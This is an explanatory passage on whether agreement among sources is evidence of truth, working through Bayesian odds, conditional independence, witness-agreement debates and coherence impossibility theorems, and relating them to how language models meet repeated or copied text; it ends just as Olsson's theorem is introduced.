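# Whether agreement between sources is good evidence of truth for language models

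## Sources, agreement and what a language model sees

People tend to believe a claim more when several sources make it than when only one does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to respond the same way. Whether the extra confidence is justified is an old question in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that applies probability theory to belief and evidence. The question now also matters in practice, because language models answer people's questions using collections of text in which the same statement may appear many times.

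Suppose a user asks a model what year a certain bridge opened, and a search returns ten web pages that all give 1932. One page would already be some reason to answer 1932. How much the others add depends on where their writers got the date. If ten local historians each read the opening-day newspaper in the archive, the tenth page counts as much as any of the others. If nine web editors instead copied the sentence from the first page, their pages add no evidence, though they may look the same as pages by the historians.

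A source is anything that makes a claim, such as a person, a news outlet, a document or a model. A report is one statement of a claim by one source. The ten pages are ten sources, and they give ten reports of the same claim. Reports agree when they make the same claim.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

Most people would call the ten pages consistent. The word has at least three meanings, and arguments about evidence go wrong when the meaning changes partway through.

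Agreement means that several sources make the same claim, while coherence means that different claims fit together or support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates coherence with three claims about a robbery: John was at the crime scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. No two of these claims logically imply the third, but any two make the third more probable. This relation is much stronger than logical consistency, which requires only that the claims could all be true at once. "John owns a gun" and "the Danube flows into the Black Sea" are consistent, but neither supports the other.

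The third meaning of agreement is that a claim fits what the reader already believes. This requires no second report. Someone who knows that the steel for the bridge arrived in 1931 will easily accept a single page that dates the bridge to 1932.

People use all three as signs of truth. *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016), a review of psychological research, lists five questions that people ask about a claim. Three of them match the three meanings: whether others believe it, whether it tells a good story, and whether it is compatible with one's own beliefs. The other two are how much evidence supports it and whether its source is credible. People can answer each question with some effort, for example by looking up a poll or checking whether the parts of a story logically fit, or they can go by feel. When they go by feel, a familiar claim seems popular,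 a story that flows seems coherent, and a statement that is easy to take in seems to match what they know. This makes the three hard to tell apart, because a claim that is easy to process for any reason seems better on every question. Hearing a claim often is a fair sign that many people hold it, but according to Schwarz and colleagues people are bad at remembering how often they heard something and from whom, so a small group that repeats itself can seem like a large one.

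Philosophers often treat agreement as the extreme case of coherence, since nothing fits a claim better than the same claim again, but it is safer to separate the two when judging evidence. Ten reports of one date can be wrong only about that date, whereas any of the three parts of the story about John could be false while the others are true. Coherence also doesn't show where the claims came from. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality and is usually not true. Olsson describes coherence as a "horizontal" property, which holds among the contents of reports, and reliability as a "vertical" one, which connects a report to the fact it is about. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone, but reliability depends on how the text came to be written.

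### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

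The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Arbital's online guide *Bayes' rule* uses the example of a murder with two suspects. Miss Scarlet starts out twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, so the odds for Plum are 1 to 2. The weapon turns out to be a lead pipe. Plum would use a pipe 60% of the time and Scarlet 6%, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 10 to 2, so Plum is now five times as likely as Scarlet to be the killer.

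Suppose that, before opening any page, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge opened in 1932, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a page of this kind would give 1932 with probability 60% if that is the right year and 20% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so reading one page that gives 1932 raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

Under the same rule, fit with prior belief belongs in the odds before the evidence. A reader who knows about the steel delivery might start at even odds instead of 1 to 4, and the page, which still multiplies the odds by 3, would move them to 3 to 1. Raising the factor as well, because the page "confirms what we knew", would count the steel delivery twice. Fit can still matter indirectly, because a page whose other claims clash with well-established facts probably has a low likelihood ratio for this claim too.

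### Why the false case matters

The strength of a report as evidence depends as much on the bottom half of the ratio, the probability that the report would exist even if the claim were false, as on the top half. People who assess a report naturally ask how well it matches the claim, which covers only the top half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a medical example. Suppose that severe chest pain and shortness of breath both accompany every heart attack, so that the top half of the ratio is the same for both symptoms. Chest pain is still far better evidence of a heart attack, because shortness of breath is much more common among people who are not having one.

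The same holds for web pages. A tourist site might print 1932 as an opening date with probability 90% whether or not that is the right year, because its staff copy whatever date is in circulation. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the page is no evidence for the date, however firmly it states it. An engineering society that seldom mentions opening dates might print 1932 with probability 30% if the year is right and 3% if it is wrong, which gives a ratio of 10. The society is much less likely to print the date at all, but if it does, its page is strong evidence that the date is right.

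Evidence supports a claim "by undermining its competitors", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it. The less likely a page would be to give 1932 if the bridge had opened in 1931 or 1934, the more strongly it supports 1932. The philosopher C. I. Lewis's argument for trusting unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story rests on how unlikely their agreement would be if the story were false, since a false witness could have told many other stories.

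The bottom half of the ratio is also harder to estimate. If the bridge opened in 1932, most pages about it will give that year, and you need no special knowledge to see that. But to judge how likely a page would be to give 1932 if that year were wrong, you need to know something about how its author got the date.

### Reliability and conditional independence

A source's reliability is how many times likelier it is to report a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. The page that reports a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false has a ratio of 3. Olsson calls a report partially reliable when it raises the probability of its content without making it certain. The report must therefore be likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, but still possible if the claim is false. Both limits matter for agreement, because a second source is superfluous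 if the first is fully reliable, and a source with a ratio of 1 adds no evidence.

This is a narrower notion than being right most of the time. In a desert where it rains three days a year, a forecaster who predicts a dry day every morning is right more than 99% of the time. But the forecast is just as certain to be "dry" on wet days as on dry ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence about whether it will rain.

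Reliability is enough to weigh one report. For two or more, one must also know how the reports depend on each other. Reports are conditionally independent if, once it is fixed whether the claim is true, one report tells nothing more about whether another will be made. Write A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the first and second reports. The condition then has two parts:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

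P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

The bar means "given". In the bridge example, the second line requires that if 1932 is the wrong year, the second page has a 20% chance of giving it whether or not the first page did. In Olsson's account, the idea behind the condition is that each report depends directly only on the fact, not on other reports.

The word "conditionally" is essential to the definition, because two good sources are not independent in the plain sense. Before either page is read, the chance that the second gives 1932 is 28%, averaged over the cases where 1932 is right and where it is wrong. Once the first page has given 1932, that chance rises to about 37%, because 1932 is now more likely to be right and the second page tends to follow the facts. This connection is harmless, and its absence would be a reason to doubt that both sources were good. A connection is harmful if it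 remains when the truth is held fixed. For example, the condition fails if 1932 is wrong and the first page's mistake makes the second page more likely to make the same one.

Sources can fail to be independent even when their writers have had no contact. Two people who never read each other's pages may both have used the same faulty guidebook. A shared origin, meaning one observation or document from which several reports derive, links the errors in those reports as surely as copying does.

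Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets out the calculation for a layperson who hears two experts agree, and it extends to any number of sources. The tenth page's contribution is the probability that it gives 1932 when the other nine do and 1932 is right, divided by the probability that it gives 1932 when the other nine do and 1932 is wrong. Under conditional independence, the other nine pages don't affect these probabilities, so the ratio is 60% over 20%, or 3, the same as for the first page. The tenth page then raises the probability that 1932 is right only from about 99.98% to 99.99%, though the remaining chance of error still falls by two thirds. If the tenth page's editor copies the first page, both probabilities are 100% and the ratio is 1. Most real pages fall between these two cases.

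### How reports reach a language model

A language model can encounter many reports of the same claim in its training text, in documents supplied by a search tool, and in text written by other models.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Given "Mary had a little", an example from CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, it gives "lamb" a high probability. Developers train the model to do this by having it predict the next word repeatedly across an enormous body of text. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually follows more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this stage pretraining. Further training on questions with suitable answers then teaches the model to follow instructions.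 The model writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

A language model learns facts and writers' habits through the same task of predicting text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model can learn who wrote *A Room of One's Own* from having to predict the words "Virginia Woolf", and that a model trained repeatedly on sentences such as "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns. The prediction task by itself does not distinguish the fact about the book from the habit of writers. The probability that a model assigns to "1932" after "The bridge opened in" is primarily an estimate of how such a sentence continues, and it can differ from the probability that the bridge opened in 1932. Ten pages with the same date give ten occasions to adjust the weights towards that date, even if nine of the pages are copies.

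In retrieval, a search system finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, material in the prompt changes the output without changing the weights, so its influence lasts only as long as it stays there. The prompt has one clear advantage over training for judging agreement. The ten pages appear together, perhaps with names, dates and links, so the model could find a phrase or citation that they share. In training, the same pages are scattered among a vast number of unrelated passages, and a source's name has an effect only where it appears in the text.

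Text from other models can arrive by both of these routes, since people publish it on the web. It can also arrive directly, when a developer asks several models the same question and takes the most common answer, or has one model check another's work. Five models that all answer 1932 have probably learned from much of the same text, even though they look like five sources. Their answers may also include no link to the page where the date first appeared.

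When is agreement among sources good evidence that a claim is true? And do language models give agreement the weight it deserves, or do they respond to the bare number of reports? This report starts with conditionally independent witnesses, where the arithmetic is simple and agreement is most powerful. It then covers coherence, where the results are much less encouraging, because no measure of how well claims fit together tracks their probability in general, even when the sources are independent. The next topic is copies and shared origins, and how much of the text on the web consists of them. These results provide a standard for examining the models themselves, first in training, then with documents in the prompt, and then with texts that other models have written. The report ends with the most obvious remedy, which is to count origins instead of reports, and with an answer to how far agreement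 deserves belief.

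## How agreement between independent witnesses raises probability

In a passage from *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. I. Lewis argues that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement makes it highly probable. This holds even though each report alone might do little to confirm the story, and the story might have been improbable to begin with. False witnesses would be very unlikely to agree because each could have told so many other stories. Lewis compares such agreement to drawing one marble after another from a very large lot and getting the only white one every time.

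Lewis wanted to explain why people may trust their memories, which they can mostly check only against other memories. He argued that memories that fit together support one another as the witnesses do, but only if each has at least some credibility by itself. How much it has hardly matters, because a less credible memory just needs more others to agree with it. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows this. Four independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise the odds of a claim from 1:9 to 9:1. With a ratio of 1.1 it takes 47 reports, and with a ratio of exactly 1 no number is enough.

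Laurence BonJour used Lewis's witness example in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) but rejected Lewis's condition that each report have some credibility on its own. BonJour was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together and not by a foundation of beliefs that are credible on their own. Lewis's condition would bring such a foundation back. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, quotes BonJour's reply that in Lewis's own example "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". BonJour argued that as long as the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement eventually leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation. He thought this held even for habitual liars, whose reports are each "much more likely to be false than true".

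### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that, on a natural reading, BonJour was wrong about two witnesses, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Suppose that Ann and Ben each report a claim A, and write E₁ for Ann's report and E₂ for Ben's. On this reading, BonJour needs three things to be true together:

- The reports are conditionally independent.
- Each report is worthless alone: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
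- The two reports together are evidence: P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

The proof takes the first two as given and shows that the third is then false.

1. Ann's report leaves the probability of A unchanged, so it leaves the odds unchanged too. By Bayes' rule its likelihood ratio must be 1, which means that P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not-A). The same goes for Ben's report.
2. By conditional independence, the probability that both of them report A if it is true is P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A). If A is false, it is P(E₁ | not-A) × P(E₂ | not-A).
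3. By step 1, these two products are equal. The likelihood ratio of the pair of reports is therefore 1 × 1 = 1.
4. The odds of A stay where they were, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

Twenty worthless witnesses are no better than two, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying 1s always gives 1. Agreement can be such strong evidence when each report has some value because the ratios are then above 1, and their product grows with every independent witness who agrees.

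Both results depend on conditional independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that without it, two pieces of evidence that each support a claim can lose their force when combined, or even count against it. For example, one glowing review is some evidence that a restaurant is good, but two glowing reviews with identical wording suggest that the owner wrote both. The encyclopedia adds that Lewis used a weaker notion of independence, under which individually worthless reports can together support a claim. The proof therefore supports Lewis's conclusion only if independence means conditional independence.

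The proof also covers only reports of the same claim, whereas memories usually support each other without making the same claim, like the three claims about John and the robbery. According to Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Olsson later argued that sources need some credibility of their own in such cases too.

### Ten suspects

Suppose that one of ten suspects committed a crime, and that each is equally likely to be guilty, so the probability that Smith did it is 10%. Each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If Smith did it, a witness names Smith with probability 0.3. If Smith is innocent, the witness makes a mistake with probability 0.7, and one mistake in nine lands on Smith, so the probability is 0.7/9, or about 0.08. The likelihood ratio of one report is therefore

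0.3 ÷ (0.7/9) = 0.3 × 9 / 0.7 = 3.86

The probability that Smith did it starts at 10%. Although each witness is wrong more than twice as often as right, one report naming Smith raises the probability to 30%, a second independent report raises it to 62%, and a third to 86%.

Such poor witnesses are useful because their correct answers all give the same name, while their mistakes are spread over nine others. With n possible answers and a witness who is right with probability r, the ratio is r × (n − 1) / (1 − r). On a yes-or-no question n is 2, so all mistakes give the same wrong answer and the ratio falls to r / (1 − r). For a witness who is right 30% of the time this is 0.43, so a "yes" from that witness is evidence for "no". A witness on a yes-or-no question would have to be right 79% of the time to match the 3.86 of the ten-suspect case.

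The table gives the probability of a claim after one, two and three independent reports from witnesses who are right 30% of the time.

| Possible answers | Before any report | One report | Two reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% | 95% | 99.9% |

After a single report, the number of possible answers doesn't affect the probability that the report is true. If the list of suspects is longer, a mistaken witness is less likely to name Smith, but Smith is also less likely to be guilty in the first place, and the two effects cancel exactly. A second report also naming Smith raises the probability of his guilt more when the list is longer, because the first report has already offset the low starting probability.

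Olsson compares two witnesses who both say that Steve committed a robbery with two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, but the agreement on Steve alone is much more striking. The table shows this difference from the second report onwards. By the same reasoning, two pages that give the same exact date for a bridge's opening support each other more than two pages that agree only on the decade.

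The calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Roche points out that witnesses who have never spoken to one another may all have a strong reason to accuse the same person. Suppose that one suspect, Jones, looks like a villain, and that when he is innocent, half of all mistaken witnesses name him. Then 35% of witnesses name him if he is innocent and only 30% if he is guilty, so the ratio is below 1. Three independent witnesses who all name Jones would lower the probability of his guilt from 10% to about 7%. So even when there are many possible answers, the strength of the evidence from agreement depends on whether one wrong answer is especially tempting.

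The ten suspects also help explain why BonJour's claim sounds right. In Roche's version of the case, each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. A truth-teller always names the culprit, and a liar always names someone innocent. Such a witness doesn't sound credible, but twenty of them who all named Smith would convince almost anyone. Olsson and the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji answered that these witnesses are quite informative. Because a liar has nine names to choose from, the ratio for one report is 0.5 × 9 / 0.5 = 9, and a single accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%.

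A worthless witness in this case has a 90% chance of being a liar and a 10% chance of being a truth-teller. If Smith is guilty, three such witnesses will all name Smith only if all three are truth-tellers, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If Smith is innocent, all three must be liars who happen to choose Smith, which has a probability of 0.9³ × (1/9)³, also 1 in 1,000. Their agreement is equally unlikely whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so it is not evidence of guilt.

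### Can agreement create credibility after all?

Defenders of BonJour accept the algebra but dispute what it means for a report to be worthless, or for two reports to be independent.

Roche argues that BonJour meant something different by "no credibility". On this reading, a report has no credibility if it leaves the statement it supports with a probability of exactly 50%, and negative credibility if the probability is lower. BonJour's claim is then true, and the ten suspects illustrate it. One accusation leaves Smith probably innocent, but three make Smith probably guilty. Even habitual liars can sometimes provide evidence. If there are a hundred suspects, a witness who tells the truth one time in twenty is 5.2 times as likely to accuse Smith if Smith is guilty as if Smith is innocent. With ten suspects, that ratio is 0.47.

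A drawback of this reading is that BonJour no longer disagrees with Lewis. Agreement raises probability only if each report has a ratio above 1, which is the credibility Lewis required. Olsson objected that BonJour's theory was supposed to differ from Lewis's precisely by not requiring it. Roche replied that credibility in this sense is a statistical fact about a source, whereas justification depends on the believer's evidence. For example, BonJour's character Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His belief that the President is in New York makes it more probable that the President is there, but according to coherentists the belief is unjustified because nothing else he believes supports it.

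This reply may save coherentism as a theory of justification, but agreement between individually worthless reports still doesn't make them more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Roche's definition of "no credibility" non-standard and says it is doubtful that BonJour held it. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism in later work.

Huemer came to reject the 1997 refutation. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derived a general condition under which agreement between two sources can raise the probability of a claim even though neither has any credibility alone. A 2011 article, which Huemer summarises in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, revises both premises of the proof. The point of requiring independence was to exclude cases such as Ben asking Ann what she will say and then repeating it. A weaker condition also excludes them:

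P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A)

In words, once Ann has asserted A, Ben is likelier to assert it too if it is true than if it is false.

If this condition replaces conditional independence, reports that are not evidence individually can be evidence together. Suppose that A is as likely to be true as false, and that Ann and Ben each assert it half the time whether or not it is true. Neither report alone is then evidence for A. Suppose also that they always do the same thing when A is true, but each decides separately at random when it is false. Both assert A with probability 50% if it is true and 25% if it is false, so their agreement doubles the odds of A. The same probabilities apply to both staying silent, so their silence also doubles the odds. Huemer shows that this happens in every such case, and assumes that coherentists would not want it.

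Huemer solves this by also changing the definition of a worthless report. A report is now worthless if it does not change the probability of A when the other witness does not report the same thing: P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A), and the same with Ann and Ben swapped. The revised conditions are consistent, and a witness's silence no longer confirms anything.

Another problem with this rescue is that each report still has some credibility, in Lewis's sense, even under Huemer's revised conditions. Suppose Ann has asserted A and Ben has not yet spoken. If Ben agrees, the probability of A will end up higher than it was before Ann spoke, and if he doesn't, it will return to that earlier value. The current probability of A is a weighted average of those two outcomes, so Ann's report must already have raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that both of the original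 conditions are standard tools of probability theory. Conditional independence, for instance, is the basis of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

According to Duddy (2013), *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, the impossibility results also do not apply when the witnesses agree on incidental details. The ten suspects can show how this might work. Suppose the culprit dropped an umbrella in one of twenty equally likely colours. A truth-teller gives the right name and colour, while a liar names an innocent suspect and makes up a colour at random. Each witness is again nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, so a single accusation is no evidence of guilt. Now two witnesses both say that Smith dropped a green umbrella. If Smith is guilty, both are truth-tellers and their colours must match. If Smith is innocent, both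 are liars and their colours have a one in twenty chance of matching. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 69%.

The earlier proof still holds for the accusations alone. If the two colours had differed, at least one witness would have been lying, and Smith would have been innocent. Someone who never hears about the umbrella has to average over the matching and differing cases, so the accusations give them no evidence about whether Smith is guilty.

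In this example, agreement makes a worthless accusation valuable, but only because each witness is already slightly credible about the umbrella. One report of green raises the probability of green from 5% to 14.5%. When the colours match, the witnesses are probably truth-tellers, which makes their accusation believable too.

Some coherentists would rather give up the probability calculus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ted Poston, who argues that the result against BonJour is an artefact of that framework and need not affect theories in which beliefs cohere by explaining one another. But without the probability calculus, coherentists can't calculate how much a given agreement raises the probability that a claim is true.

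### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same arithmetic applies to votes. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority. His jury theorem assumes that the votes are conditionally independent and that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and about 98% in a group of 101.

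If each voter is right 60% of the time, a vote for "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote for "no" divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. A vote of 51 to 50 gives no more evidence than one voter's opinion. But in a group of 101 the typical result is about 61 to 40, and a margin of 21 votes multiplies the odds by almost 5,000. Large groups are more reliable because the expected margin grows with the number of voters.

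If there are more than two options, a group's most common answer can be right even when each voter is right less than half the time. In a large group of witnesses like those in the ten-suspect case, about 30% will name the culprit and about 8% will name each innocent suspect. The culprit will almost certainly get the most votes, though not a majority.

If voters on a yes-or-no question are each right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (Hudson, 2026) quotes Descartes's warning that on difficult questions one person is much more likely to find the truth than many. His doubt is about the voters' competence, so adding more voters of the same kind does not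 resolve it.

Hudson also attacks the assumption of independence, and rejects arguments from agreement in general, whether between witnesses, voters or experiments. If such arguments worked, a scientist could repeat one slightly reliable experiment with trivial changes and raise the support for a hypothesis as high as it can go. Hudson thinks the repetitions satisfy conditional independence, because if the hypothesis is true, the result of one run doesn't affect the probability of the next result.

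But conditional independence must also hold if the hypothesis is false, and repetitions usually don't meet that condition. If a badly calibrated instrument caused the first wrong result, it will probably cause the second as well. Hudson himself argues that repetitions share causes unrelated to whether the hypothesis is true. This is a good reason to check that results are independent before multiplying their ratios, but it doesn't show that independent results add nothing.

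Real juries have the same difficulty, because a forged letter that fools one juror will probably fool the others.

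## The impossibility results on coherence and truth

Witnesses who all name Smith make the same claim. Often, though, reports make different claims, and readers are impressed by how well they fit together, as with the three claims about John and the robbery. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, start from the common-sense idea that a story's coherence is at least some reason to believe it. If so, when two stories come from equally good sources, the more coherent one should be more probable.

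Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if more coherence means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. Two theorems from the 2000s show that no informative measure is truth-conducive in general. The theorems hold even when the sources are independent and each report is some evidence by itself, which are the conditions under which agreement is the strongest evidence of truth.

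### Two measures of coherence

Shogenji proposed a measure in 1999 that compares the probability that two claims are both true with what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated:

Shogenji measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Unrelated claims score 1, claims that support each other score more, and claims that count against each other score less. In 2002 David Glass and Olsson independently proposed a measure of overlap, which compares the probability that both claims are true with the probability that at least one is:

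Overlap measure = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This score runs from 0, for claims that cannot both be true, to 1, for claims that are always true together. Both formulas extend naturally to larger sets. All the probabilities are the claims' probabilities before anyone reports them.

Suppose again that ten suspects are equally likely to have committed a crime. The table scores four pairs of reports, three of them from Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005).

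| First witness says it was | Second witness says it was | Shogenji | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | Steve | 10 | 1 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, Martin or David | 3.3 | 1 |
| Steve | Steve or Martin | 5 | 0.5 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, John or James | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The measures rank the second and third pairs in opposite orders. Overlap is perfect whenever two witnesses say exactly the same thing, however vague, whereas the Shogenji score also depends on how specific they are. Olsson explains that overlap measures how far claims agree, while the Shogenji score measures how striking their agreement is. The Shogenji score also depends on the number of witnesses. If a third witness also names Steve, it rises from 10 to 100, while the overlap stays at 1.

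Philosophers have proposed many other measures of coherence, some of which average the support between all the parts of a set of claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers are far from a consensus on which is best. The theorems hold regardless, because they assume only that a coherence score is a function of the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

### Does an added detail make a story less probable?

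Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994, without relying on a theorem, that coherence is not truth-conducive. Adding a detail that explains the rest of a story often makes the story more coherent. But the new detail could itself be false, so the fuller story is less likely to be true as a whole.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These two claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Yet the three claims together cannot be more probable than the first two alone.

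Suppose that Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo, which has 45 birds that fly, 4 penguins, 1 ostrich and 50 flightless animals that are not birds. Tweety has a 5% chance of being a flightless bird and a 4% chance of being a penguin. Rick's claim that Tweety is a penguin therefore raises the Shogenji score from 0.18 to 3.6 but lowers the probability that the whole story is true from 5% to 4%.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that these are the wrong probabilities to compare, because they leave out the evidence the reports provide. The right comparison is between the probability of the two claims given Jane's and Carl's reports and the probability of all three claims given all three reports. Suppose that the sources are independent and that each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability that both claims are true is 34% after two reports, and the probability that all three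 are true is 79% after Rick's. The fuller story is now more than twice as probable as the shorter one was after two reports, because Rick's report is further evidence for the only kind of animal that fits everything the others said.

The laws of probability still hold. Given all three reports, Tweety is slightly more likely to be a flightless bird (81%) than a penguin (79%). Klein and Warfield's argument fails only because they leave out the evidence that came with the added detail.

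The example also reveals a fault in the overlap measure, whose score falls from 0.05 to 0.04 when Rick's claim is added. Adding a claim can never raise this score, because it cannot raise the probability that all the claims are true or lower the probability that at least one is.

### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

Conditioning on the reports removes Klein and Warfield's objection, but a deeper one remains. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider four conditions on coherence, each of which looks reasonable:

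- **Separability:** the more coherent a set of claims is, the more confident one may be that all of them are true, other things being equal.
- **Holism:** coherence applies to sets of several claims, and not only to how well a single claim fits background beliefs.
- **Ordering:** of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these comparisons are transitive.
- **Probabilism:** the coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its claims and their combinations.

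The theorem is that no notion of coherence meets all four.

In the model behind the proof, each claim comes from a different source. The sources are equally reliable, and whether a source makes its report depends only on whether its own claim is true. Bovens and Hartmann describe reliability with a number r, which is 1 minus the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A worthless source has an r of 0, a source with a ratio of 2 has an r of 0.5, and one with a ratio of 10 has an r of 0.9. Write a₀ for the prior probability that all n claims are true, a₁ for the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

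P* = a₀ / Σ aᵢ(1 − r)ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to the whole set. A source is 1 − r times as likely to report a false claim as a true one. If i of the claims are false, i sources must have gone wrong, so that possibility counts for only (1 − r)ⁱ of its prior probability.

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims. In both, the prior probability that all three are true is 5%.

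| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | P* at r = 0.9 | P* at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

For the first set at r = 0.9, the calculation is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.001) = 0.61

The second set is more probable than the first if the sources are good, but less probable if they are poor. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main alternative to "all true" is "one false", which is less probable in the second set. Poor sources make two mistakes fairly often, so the 0.70 in the second set greatly lowers its probability. The order reverses at a likelihood ratio of 5.

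The theorem can be proved without a formula for coherence. By Probabilism, the coherence of the two sets does not depend on how reliable the sources are. If the first set is more coherent, Separability fails at r = 0.9, and if the second is more coherent, it fails at r = 0.5. The first set scores higher on the overlap measure (0.11 to 0.05) and, if the three claims within each set have equal priors, on the Shogenji measure (2.2 to 0.7). Both measures therefore give the higher score to the less probable set when r = 0.9.

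The differences in the example are only a few percentage points, but they can be larger. Consider one set with prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0 and 0.75, and another with 0.05, 0, 0.95 and 0. When the sources have a ratio of 10, the first set is 71% probable and the second is 84% probable. When the ratio is 2, the first is 21% probable and the second is 17% probable.

The problem is less severe for smaller sets of claims. For a single claim, coherence is fit with background beliefs, and better fit always means a higher probability. The ranking of two pairs by probability can also reverse, but only if the prior probability that both claims are true differs between the pairs. With sets of three claims, the ranking can reverse even when the prior probability that all three are true is the same for both sets.

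Bovens and Hartmann think Ordering is the weakest of the four conditions. Symptoms that all point to one disease are clearly more coherent than symptoms that rarely occur together. But when some claims in a set support each other and others conflict, there may be no fact about whether that set is more coherent than another. Such mixtures are common. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, generated 10,000 random probability distributions for sets of each size and counted those in which the claims were related in the same way throughout, for instance all supporting one another. They found 2,400 for sets of three claims, 227 for four, nine for five and none for six.

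Without Ordering, a coherence ranking leaves the difficult pairs unranked. In *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, Meijs and Douven (2006) suggest the milder remedy of ranking such pairs as equally coherent, an option Olsson also noticed. Bovens and Hartmann's version of Separability rules this out because it requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable, but Meijs and Douven see no reason for a coherentist to accept that requirement.

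Ties between some sets force ties between others. A third set, with prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.50, is 58% probable at r = 0.9 and 16% at r = 0.5. Like the first set, it is more probable than the second at one of these levels of reliability and less probable at the other, so it must also be tied with the second in coherence. The first and third sets must then be equally coherent, even though the first is more probable at every level of reliability. Chains of ties like this connect almost all sets of three claims with the same prior probability of being jointly true, so a ranking that uses ties to avoid every reversal can hardly distinguish between such sets.

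### Olsson's theorem

Bovens and Hartmann's example involves three different claims from sources of known reliability. Olsson's theorem concerns a case that looks easier, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim but their reliability is unknown.

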